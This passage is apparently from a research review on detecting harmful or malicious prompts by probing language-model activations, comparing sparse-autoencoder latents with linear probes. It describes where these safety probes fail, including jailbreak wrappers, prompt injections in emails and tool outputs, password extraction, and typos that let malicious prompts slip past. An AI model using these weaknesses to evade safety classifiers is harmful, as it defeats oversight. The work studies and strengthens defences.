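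Fine-tuning improved single latents, which is more direct evidence that the problem came partly from concepts the autoencoder had not learned cleanly. The "living room" latent that stopped working in French had the same kind of fault in another task, since its description was broader than what it responded to.

Smith and colleagues also worked on another kind of unclean latent, which fired on more than about 10 percent of tokens and often had no recognizable meaning. The usual penalty on the number of active latents limits only the average firing rate, so a few latents can fire almost constantly if the others fire rarely enough. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate, which removed most of the high-frequency latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse. They did not test whether the change improves probes, and they were unsure whether removing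 these latents was desirable, since some may represent real structure that nobody has interpreted.

### Directions missing from the dictionary

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favors those that best reconstruct the model's activations on the training text. A direction that matters for recognizing harm may contribute very little to those activations, so the SAE may not learn a latent for it. The probe then has to approximate the direction with other latents. A combination that works on the probe's training prompts can fail on new ones, because these latents represent other features and may not vary with the missing direction.

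If sparse classifiers generalize worse because the SAE leaves out useful information, a probe should lose performance even when it uses the entire reconstruction, and adding back the missing information should restore it. Experiments have found both effects. DeepMind found that probes on the reconstruction lost negligible performance on familiar prompts but a substantial amount on unfamiliar ones. Bricken and colleagues closed the gap in their bioweapons experiment by adding the output of a probe on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct, although shrinkage may account for some of the improvement.

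The loss on the reconstruction also helps separate this explanation from absorption and splitting, which rearrange information among the latents but, in their pure form, leave the reconstruction intact. The loss therefore suggests that some directions have no latent or that some latents stay at zero when the signal is weak, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

DeepMind tried two refinements, resetting some latents and adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data. Neither clearly helped, but the measurements may have been too noisy to reveal small gains, so the results are only weak evidence against a simple shortage of latents as the explanation.

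### Spurious patterns with their own latents

SAEs learn directions for whatever varies in text, including question marks, languages and academic formatting. Their training doesn't distinguish patterns related to harm from other patterns. A sparse probe selects latents only by how well they separate the training labels, so there is no reason to expect it to select latents related to harm over others that also separate those labels.

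This explanation predicts that a reviewer could restore most of the lost performance by removing irrelevant latents. In the results so far, however, removing the academic-formatting latent did not improve Anthropic's classifier on human-written prompts, and pruning recovered only a small part of the loss on the "living room" task. Smith and colleagues add that using SAE latents to clean their data was in effect this kind of pruning, but it also helped the dense probe, and the performance gap remained.

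The explanation is also incomplete, because any cue that has a latent is present in the raw activations, where a dense probe can learn it too. It explains why sparse probes do worse only if they rely more heavily on such cues. That is plausible, because a probe with ten inputs gives each one a large weight, so a single bad latent can cause many errors, while a dense probe may combine so many signals that some of their errors cancel out. DeepMind's published results don't test this.

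Dense probes can also deteriorate when concepts are correlated in the training data. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between pairs of concepts, for instance by making sentences about science more often positive in tone. Their linear probes performed steadily until the correlation reached about 0.5 and then got worse, and they kept a clear advantage over SAEs only until about 0.9. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, remained stable throughout. The advantage of dense probes therefore depends on training data in which the intended concept and the concepts correlated with it occur separately often enough.

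Missing or distorted directions have the most direct support of the four explanations, because DeepMind measured the loss on the same prompts where the probes failed. Splitting and absorption fit the evidence well. Harmful intent may not be a function of a few concepts, but this is difficult to test with SAEs this imperfect.

### The dispute between Sam Marks and Neel Nanda

Marks objected that the experiment provided little evidence about SAEs, whatever had caused the gap. He thought that even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into a complete set of concepts that people understand, sparse probes might not generalize substantially better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better if they depend on only a few concepts from a sensible set, which isn't a claim about SAEs or even about neural networks.

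The toy example is a case of what Marks describes. Its dictionary is perfect and its sparse probe still fails.

Marks was responding to Nanda's remark that researchers had initially hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break the activations down completely. Nanda still considered the first hope promising. The probing experiment was meant to gather evidence on the other two, and he thought a complete and crisp decomposition should have produced better probes. In his reply to Marks, he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

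Their disagreement depends largely on whether harmful intent is one of the model's own concepts. If it is, a perfect dictionary would have a latent for it, that latent alone would be enough for a good probe, and the failure would be due to flaws in the SAEs. If the model only has concepts for particular kinds of harm, then Marks is right that a perfect dictionary might not help. Nanda allowed for this possibility but argued that it made little practical difference, because people care about detecting harmful intent, and a method that fails at it while a linear probe succeeds is less useful.

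They also disagree about which methods should lose credibility. Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. When such a probe beats an SAE, he concludes that the task needed interpretability of any kind less than people had thought. On that reading, DeepMind drew too narrow a lesson from this experiment when it moved away from SAEs in particular, though Marks accepted that other evidence, such as poor reconstructions, counted against SAEs specifically.

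Marks thinks it is a fairer test to let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. His group had already run a version of this test when it excluded latents related to gender from a biography classifier. Suppose every harmful training prompt contains a role-play and no harmless prompt does. A probe could then learn to detect the role-play instead of the harm, because both fit the labels equally well. A person who reads the latents' descriptions can identify the ones for role-play and exclude them. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in such situations, where people want to oversee part of a model's processing but have no data that isolates it. He attributes only about 35 percent of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated.

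Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would come up much in practice, because someone with enough time to inspect latents could create the missing data instead. That seems right for known jailbreaks, since a developer can easily write harmless requests inside a role-play template. It is less convincing for jailbreaks that don't exist yet, because nobody can write those examples in advance. A person could still restrict a probe to latents that concern harm and hope that they continue to fire. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had a language model review latents for pruning. Their "living room" result shows the main risk, which is that the most sensible latent can be the one that fails.

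### When the model's concept differs from the label

A commenter in the same discussion as Marks thought the experiment was unfair to SAEs for a different reason. SAEs are interesting because they may find the concepts a model actually uses, but the experiment started with a human definition of harmful intent and looked for it inside the model. A linear probe is close to ideal for that purpose because it is trained directly to find the direction that best matches the labels.

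The commenter imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's label. A sparse probe would select the latent for this concept and add a few others to correct the remaining errors. This could work very well on familiar prompts, but the corrections fit the errors in the training data, and unfamiliar prompts may produce different errors. The argument that sparse probes generalize better assumes that the dictionary contains the concepts behind the labels.

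The commenter thinks interpretability researchers should care about the model's own concept even where it differs from the human one. If so, predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a more revealing test than matching a benchmark. Yeo and colleagues found that a few latents predicted refusal better than a dense probe did, but they had picked those latents for their role in refusal, so the comparison is inconclusive.

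For a safeguard, the argument changes the explanation of the errors more than the conclusion. A company wants to detect requests that are harmful by its own standards. If the SAE's dictionary faithfully represents a slightly different concept, the detector still makes mistakes.

The commenter also claimed that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can, because latents are basically linear functions of the activations and contain less information. The commenter is right about the information, since the latents are computed from the activations. But the encoder sets weak values to zero, so the latents are not linear functions of the activations. A probe on the latents can therefore draw boundaries that no linear probe on the activations can, which could in principle be an advantage.

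### A test with a known dictionary

No one has a perfect dictionary for a real language model, so the claim that even a perfect SAE might not help can be tested directly only on artificial data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activations from concepts they had chosen, so they knew the true dictionary. They argue that both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and that a method from classical statistics can succeed.

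They first distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Concepts are linearly represented if the activations are a weighted sum of concept directions, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activations can recover them. Concepts can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. When there are more concepts than dimensions, their directions have to overlap, and other active concepts interfere with reading any one of them.

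For one million possible concepts of which 100 are active at once, recovering all of them in theory takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough only for the nonlinear method. These figures indicate only rough scale because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors.

The nonlinear method treats each input as a separate problem. Given a dictionary W and the activations h of one token, it searches for the latent values z that minimize

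½ ‖h − W z‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The formula resembles the one for training an SAE, but the dictionary stays fixed and only z changes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the FISTA algorithm, which starts with all latents at zero and typically takes 100 to 300 steps. Each step adjusts the latents to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks every value slightly and sets the smallest to zero. An SAE replaces this search with an encoder that estimates the latents in a single step, using patterns learned from its training data. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortization gap.

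FISTA's search can tell overlapping latents apart in cases where a single encoding step can't. Suppose two latents have directions with d₁·d₂ = 0.5, and the activations are exactly d₁. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activations with each direction gets 1 for the first latent and 0.5 for the second, although the second concept is absent. A threshold above 0.5 would remove this false activation, but it would also miss weak cases in which the second concept is present. FISTA drives the second latent to zero because the first already explains the activations.

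In the main experiments, the label was positive if the strength of a single concept, which ranged from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.5. This concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the other half in the OOD test. A classifier that relied on the concepts that appeared with it in training would therefore fail the test. A jailbreak that puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar setting is a roughly comparable shift.

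| Method | Dictionary | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with the true dictionary | Known | About 0.97, with up to 10,000 concepts |
| FISTA with its own learned dictionary | Learned without labels | 0.92, with up to 500 concepts |
| Linear probe on raw activations | None | 0.83 in the same comparison |
| SAE latents | Learned without labels | No consistent advantage over raw activations |

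The result for the true dictionary, which the researchers call the oracle, bears on the argument between Marks and Nanda. Given this perfect dictionary and a careful search for the active latents, an ordinary logistic regression on those latents generalized much better than a dense probe. But the label in that experiment depended on one concept that was in the dictionary. In the toy example, the label covered ten kinds of harm, half of them missing from the training data, and a perfect dictionary did not help. Whether one would improve the detection of harmful intent depends on which of these cases the task resembles.

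### Badly learned dictionaries

To find out what was wrong with the SAEs, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this should have brought the results close to the oracle's. They measured the average correlation between each true concept and its best-matching latent. For most SAEs it was only about 0.15 to 0.4, with or without the replacement, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. They concluded that the main limit is the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong.

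This supports the view that SAEs learn concepts uncleanly, and locates the problem in the directions they learn. More training data did not fix it. With 100 concepts, most SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, while the alternative method improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000.

Several results complicate this conclusion. TopK SAEs learned quite good directions when there were only 100 concepts. Elsewhere in the paper, replacing the encoder consistently improved on the plain SAEs and closed part of the gap, so the encoder was evidently part of the problem. With 5,000 concepts, neither the SAEs nor the alternative method found the right directions, and the alternative did worse than the linear probe. A language model presumably has far more than 5,000 concepts, so the oracle shows what would be possible with a dictionary that nobody yet knows how to learn.

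These SAEs may also not be representative of those used on language models. In the smaller tests, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90 percent of their latents, so they were hardly sparse. The Gemma Scope SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used had about 114 active latents out of 131,000. Some of the faults in the artificial setting may come from poorly tuned SAEs and may be less severe in those used on language models.

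Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the method on real activations, using eight text-classification tasks with labels such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text. The dictionaries had 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B. These are the average test accuracies:

| Model | FISTA with its own dictionary | SAE latents | Linear probe |
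|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. Its average advantage was about 1.2 percentage points over the SAE, but less than 0.2 over the linear probe on either model. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so, as the researchers point out, these results don't show whether FISTA generalizes better under distribution shift.

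Searching for each token's latents also takes a lot of computation. In the version the paper describes, one step with 16,384 latents takes roughly 270 million multiplications, and the evaluation used 200 steps. That is more than ten times the computation Gemma-2-2B itself needs for a token, whereas a linear probe adds almost nothing. A company would need a much larger gain in accuracy to justify this in a detector that runs on every prompt.

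### Do linear probes fail too?

The theory in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* predicts that a linear probe can be perfect on familiar data and still fail on new combinations of concepts. But DeepMind's dense probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so the prediction does not hold for linear probes in general. Several differences between the two experiments could explain why it held in one and not in the other.

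The artificial task was harder than DeepMind's for a reason that has little to do with new combinations. The deciding concept was present in every OOD example, and the classifier had to judge whether the concept's strength was above or below 0.5. Many examples must have been close to that threshold. Most prompts in DeepMind's data were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so the probe needed much less precision.

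The directions in the artificial data were also random, and no concept was treated differently from the others. A language model learns its directions, and its later layers have to use them. Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests should lead it to represent harm strongly and separately from other concepts. The limit of about 20,000 dimensions applies to recovering every concept linearly, and one important concept can be easy to read even if most are not. The results on the artificial data hint at this, because the linear probes stayed fairly accurate on their one label even when linear methods could no longer recover the full set of concepts.

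Finally, DeepMind's shift may not have separated the concepts as the theory requires. Jailbreak templates accompanied only harmful requests throughout, so a probe that partly relied on the templates would have kept its high score. A classifier in the artificial experiment would also have kept its score if the deciding concept had still appeared with the concepts that usually accompany it. The linear probes for answerability transferred unreliably, which shows that dense probes on real activations can fail when the type of example changes.

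A harder test would train the classifier on harmful requests in one set of contexts and only harmless requests in another, then swap the contexts for testing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of natural-language concepts in this way.

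## Late 2025 and 2026: tests on whole datasets left out of training

DeepMind's dense probe scored about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, which left SAE probes almost no room to do better. Later researchers made the test harder by leaving entire datasets out of training. Linear probes then did much worse, sometimes worse than guessing, and SAE probes beat them on some datasets and one model.

### Near-perfect probes that failed on the next dataset

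Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested a common way of building probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of everyday prompts, using the last token's activations at the final layer. Accuracy was above 98 percent on new prompts from the same two sets.

They then tested probes on three datasets that were absent from training. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. These are the results for two of the models:

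| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar prompts | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The larger Llama probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions classified nearly every harmful request in AdvBench as harmless. It must have learned a misleading cue, likely the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that classified questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would get roughly these scores. DeepMind's team had found the reverse flaw, in which question marks were a sign of harmless prompts, and removed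 it before its final experiments.

Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out what the probes had learned:

- They trained a simple text classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on familiar data, so vocabulary alone can tell most of these datasets apart. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes recognized only 8 to 37 percent of the new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 percent.
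- They tested harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of them.

The bread experiment is the most convincing, because the prompts were harmless before and after rephrasing and only their form changed. The results were similar at early, middle and late layers and with other types of classifier.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. I think their evidence supports the narrower claim that a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset learns whatever separates the two. DeepMind's training data included harmless prompts with harmful text inside them, which makes form and vocabulary less useful as cues. Wang and colleagues did not try adding such prompts to their training data.

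When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly for at least 96.5 percent of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes therefore failed because of what they read from the activations, not because the models could not distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A probe trained on many datasets should have fewer shortcuts available, since a pattern has to work across most of them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. He works at Zenity, a company that makes security products for AI agents, and his label reflects this. It is "malicious", which is broader than harmful intent and covers four kinds of prompt:

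- harmful requests, as in AdvBench and HarmBench;
- jailbreaks, as in WildJailbreak;
- prompt injections, which try to override the instructions a model is following, often from inside an email or other document that it reads;
- attempts to make a model reveal secrets, such as a password in its instructions.

When a prompt injection is hidden in an email, the user may be innocent, so the results for harmful requests and jailbreaks are the most relevant to detecting harmful intent.

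Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, an established method for studying generalization that researchers had not adopted for this task. He merged two of the datasets because they used the same password-protection instructions, which left 17. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside one dataset, such as HarmBench.
2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Use this probe to score every prompt in HarmBench.
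4. Repeat the process until each of the 17 datasets has been the one set aside.
5. Pool the scores of all the prompts and calculate a single AUROC.

For comparison, he ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. These are the results for probes on raw activations:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
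| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of malicious-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4 percent to nearly 9 percent. Cross-validation did not reveal this increase or the large differences between the four models.

Pooling the scores is necessary because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be computed for them separately. But pooling also compares scores from different probes, whose scales may differ. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.4 and a harmless one 0.1, while another gives 0.9 and 0.6. Each ranks its own two prompts correctly, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the malicious prompt at 0.4 scores below the harmless one at 0.6. A pooled LODO score can therefore somewhat understate how well the probes rank prompts.

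The one-sided datasets also let a probe classify prompts by their source. All the prompts from the Enron email collection are harmless, so a probe can label them correctly just by recognizing Enron text. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89 percent of the time using raw activations and 97 percent using SAE latents, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. One-sided datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy under LODO, though, because accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower than in cross-validation across five datasets that contain a real mixture of both classes.

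LODO can also be too lenient, because a similar dataset may remain in training. The raw probe caught 71 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when Fomin left the datasets out one at a time, but only 45 percent when he left out both together. DeepMind's team trained on HarmBench and used AdvBench as one of its unfamiliar sources, so the similarity between the two datasets may have helped its dense probe.

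### SAE latents on the left-out datasets

For Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin also trained probes on an existing SAE with 131,072 latents, of which an average of 47 are active per token. These probes can use all the latents, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe limited to a few of them generalizes better.

The SAE probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.838 under LODO, well below the 0.912 of the raw probe. The results for individual datasets are much more mixed:

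| Dataset left out | Prompts | Contents | Raw accuracy | SAE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 15,000 | Mostly instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | Instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 92.9% |
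| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | Attacks and harmless prompts, half each | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| Enron | 10,000 | Ordinary emails | 82.6% | 85.7% |

The SAE probe was more accurate than the raw probe on 9 of the 17 datasets. Over all prompts, the raw probe was 81.8 percent accurate and the SAE probe 74.5 percent, but BIPIA accounts for about 5 of those 7 points, because it is the largest dataset and the SAE probe did very badly on it. Without BIPIA, the raw probe would score about 85 percent and the SAE probe about 83 percent. BIPIA also supplies more than a quarter of the malicious prompts used to compute the pooled AUROC, so it probably explains a good part of the AUROC gap too. Fomin doesn't report an AUROC without BIPIA.

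Excluding BIPIA, which concerns injections rather than harmful intent, the raw probe classified about 76 percent of prompts correctly across AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak combined, and the SAE probe about 77 percent. Both missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts. Their false alarm rates were similar, since each flagged just under 7 percent of the prompts in the five harmless datasets. Fomin's two probes were therefore about equally good on the kind of prompt that Smith and colleagues studied, at least at this threshold.

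The raw probe used layer 31, the model's last, and the SAE probe used layer 27, the deepest layer for which an SAE was available. This difference hardly matters, because a raw probe on layer 27 classified 82.3 percent of all prompts correctly, slightly more than the one on layer 31.

The choice of token may have mattered more. In the main comparison, both probes read the marker at the end of the user's message. When Fomin instead used the last token of the whole input, four tokens later, the SAE probe's average AUROC on the datasets with both classes rose from 0.867 to 0.904, while the raw probe's overall accuracy fell from 81.8 to 78.9 percent. The main comparison therefore uses a position that suited the raw probe better than the SAE probe. On HarmBench, however, the raw probe also did better with the later token, catching 65 percent of the requests instead of 43 percent.

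A partial repetition on Llama 3.3 70B used layer 50 for both probes, which removed the difference in layers. The raw probe classified 83.0 percent of the prompts correctly and the SAE probe 81.2 percent. The results again differed widely between datasets. On InjecAgent, where attackers plant instructions in the output of a tool that the model uses, the SAE probe caught every attack and the raw probe only 29 percent. On WildJailbreak, the raw probe scored 90 percent and the SAE probe 81 percent.

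Results for a single left-out dataset vary so much from model to model that one win or loss means little. The raw probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 99 percent of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The InjecAgent results therefore don't show that SAEs are especially good at detecting attacks through tools.

Neither probe is a strong detector of plain harmful requests. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, caught 97 percent of them in Fomin's tests and flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts. At the same false positive rate, the raw probe caught 64 percent. The raw probe did better than Llama Guard on jailbreaks and indirect injections. The comparison is uneven because Meta trained Llama Guard specifically to detect harmful requests, and a dataset can't be left out of its training now that the training is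 finished.

### The reversal on Gemma 3 27B

On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe came out ahead, with 76.2 percent of all prompts classified correctly against 68.3 percent for the raw probe. Fomin takes this as evidence that the advantage of raw activations is specific to Llama. The SAE came from Gemma Scope 2, so the result is also a rare success for DeepMind's newer SAEs in a comparison with linear probes. Set beside the AUROC figures, it looks less clear:

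| Model | Raw AUROC | Raw accuracy | SAE AUROC | SAE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.912 | 81.8% | 0.838 | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.920 | 68.3% | Not reported | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.910 | 83.0% | Not reported | 81.2% |

The raw probe on Gemma has the highest AUROC in the table but the lowest accuracy, at 68.3 percent. Labeling every prompt harmless would be right 53 percent of the time, so this accuracy is poor for a probe that ranks prompts so well.

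The likely reason is the threshold of 0.5, which affects accuracy but not AUROC. Many malicious prompts may have scored below 0.5 but still above most harmless ones.

As a rough estimate, if the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the raw probe's AUROC of 0.920 on Gemma would correspond to an accuracy of about 84 percent at the best threshold, almost 16 points above its actual accuracy. On the smaller Llama, the same formula gives 83 percent for the raw probe and 76 percent for the SAE probe, both within 2 points of the actual figures. A better threshold on Gemma might therefore have put the raw probe well ahead of the SAE probe's 76.2 percent, although the SAE probe might have gained from one too.

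Fomin examined thresholds only for the raw probe on the smaller Llama. The best threshold was 0.01 for some left-out datasets but 0.73 for another. The best single threshold for all these datasets was 0.01, by a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms.

The paper doesn't report an AUROC for the SAE probe on Gemma, so it's unclear whether the probe also ranks prompts better. It also doesn't break the Gemma comparison down by dataset, so a single large dataset could be responsible for the result, as BIPIA was on Llama. The reversal shows that an SAE probe can be more accurate at a fixed threshold of 0.5. That would be useful if it held up, since a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the prompts it will apply to. But it is weak evidence that Gemma's latents separate malicious from harmless prompts better than its raw activations do.

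### Retention scores and dataset-dependent latents

LODO also offers a way to check individual latents. If a latent reflects something that malicious prompts have in common, its weight in the probe should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. If the latent is useful only because of one dataset, the weight should shrink when that dataset is gone. Fomin measures this with a retention score:

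r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight of latent j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The score is the lowest of these ratios. Suppose a latent has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe:

| Dataset left out | New weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| WildJailbreak | 2.2 | 1.10 |
| Mosscap | 0.4 | 0.20 |

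The latent's retention score is 0.20 because most of its weight depends on Mosscap. If the weight had become negative without Mosscap, the latent would have counted as evidence against an attack instead of evidence for one.

Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28 percent were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44 percent on Gemma 3 27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14 percent and one of 0.7 gives 56 percent. The share also rises with more latents, from 25 percent of the top 20 to 43 percent of the top 200.

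Some of these latents are hard to spot without LODO. Of the 14 on Llama, 8 fired about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so counting how often they fired would have raised suspicion. The other 6 fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts and looked like good evidence of an attack. One of them kept only 3 percent of its weight when Fomin left a single dataset out of training.

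Some of these latents may not be shortcuts. Mosscap is the only dataset about extracting passwords, so a latent that responds to requests for a secret would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though such requests are real attacks in this setting. A low score shows that a latent's weight depends on one dataset, but not whether the latent responds to a quirk of that dataset or to a real kind of attack that the other datasets lack. A real signal is worth keeping for detecting new forms of misuse, even if only one dataset contains it.

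Removing the 14 latents barely changed the average AUROC on the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, with small gains on some datasets and losses on others. On Gemma, removing 22 latents raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Fomin's explanation is that with so many latents, others carry the same information and lead to the same decisions. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop under LODO.

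This is the third time that removing suspicious latents has barely improved a probe on new data, after Anthropic's academic-formatting latent and the pruning by Kantamneni and colleagues. A few bad latents are therefore less likely to be the main reason SAE probes fail, and the case for having a person review latents one at a time is weaker.

The same problem exists in the raw activations. Fomin found the 16 directions that best reveal which dataset a prompt comes from and removed them before training the raw probe. This lowered the probe's accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effect varied by dataset, with a gain of 21 points on LLMail and a loss of 34 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried,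 including ways of giving small datasets more influence, came close to closing the gap.

He thinks retention scores are more useful for explaining a probe's decisions. The usual explanation for a flagged prompt lists the latents with the largest contributions, calculated as each latent's value times its weight. Multiplying each contribution by the latent's retention score moves dataset-dependent latents down the list, and it changed the top 20 for 98 percent of the prompts he tried. No one has yet checked whether people find the new lists more helpful.

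His example of an ordinary explanation, without the retention scores, shows why a check is needed, because the probe classifies the prompt correctly, but partly because of irrelevant latents. The prompt is a jailbreak in plain English that asks a fictional AI about making energetic materials. The two latents that contribute most are for toxic role-play and harmful AI responses, which fit the prompt. But the third is for foreign languages and encodings, and the top ten also include one for garbled characters and one for multilingual text.

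### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Wang and colleagues had found that models can judge prompts well when asked, and Tillman and Mossing had improved a probe by adding a question about the text. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin combined this idea with LODO. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by stating whether the input was malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. The model processes this instruction on a temporary branch of its computation, so the reply to the user doesn't change.

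They used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B) and 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They calculated an AUROC for each of the nine by comparing its malicious prompts with one shared set of harmless prompts, then averaged the results. HarmBench and AdvBench therefore each have a separate AUROC, which Fomin's pooled figure did not provide.

On Llama, the instruction raised the average AUROC from 0.898 to 0.936. The gain was similar on Gemma, at about 3 points, and under 1 point on Qwen, where the plain probe was already strong. Some individual results on Llama bear directly on harmful intent:

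| Dataset left out | AUROC, plain probe | AUROC, with instruction | Caught at 1% false positives, plain | Caught at 1% false positives, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.983 | 0.996 | 78% | 94% |
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 0.911 | 24% | 45% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 0.961 | 18% | 43% |

AdvBench is evidently a much easier test than HarmBench, even for the same type of probe on the same model, so a near-perfect score on new data can depend a lot on which dataset was left out of training. A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss most prompts at a strict threshold. In the WildJailbreak row, the probe had an AUROC of 0.917 but caught fewer than one in five prompts at such a threshold.

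To see which part of the instruction helped, David and Fomin also tried versions with less content. An unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference on Llama. Asking the model to sort inputs into undefined classes A and B improved the average AUROC almost as much as naming the real classes. At the strict threshold, where a safeguard would operate, naming the real classes raised the average share of malicious prompts caught on Llama from 31 to 51 percent, while the A/B version caught fewer than the plain probe.

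Their measurements may also help explain why dense probes sometimes generalize. They took the average activations of malicious prompts from all sources but one, subtracted the average for harmless prompts, and tested the resulting direction on the remaining source. Without any added instruction, this gave an AUROC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen, so malicious prompts from different sources share a direction in those models, much as in the toy example with ten kinds of harm. On Gemma, the AUROC was only 0.74, and the directions for different sources were nearly at right angles to each other. Adding text after the prompt raised Gemma's AUROC to about 0.93. Whether a dense probe can rely on a shared direction seems to depend on the model and on where the activations are taken.

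David and Fomin used only raw activations. A natural next experiment would be to read SAE latents after such an instruction, because the instruction might also concentrate the signal in fewer latents.

### The same request in a different wrapper

Even ordinary typing errors act as a distribution shift. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a few typos per message made a linear probe miss noticeably more malicious prompts at a low false positive rate.

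In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, another October paper, Mei and Ma (2026) measured how much an SAE's active latents change when only the presentation of a text changes. They altered 1,000 ordinary sentences in six ways. Four added something around the sentence, such as an irrelevant remark or a label like "Prompt:", and the other two changed the punctuation or replaced a word. Using 27 SAEs for eight language models, they compared the active latents at the same point in the original sentence with and without each change.

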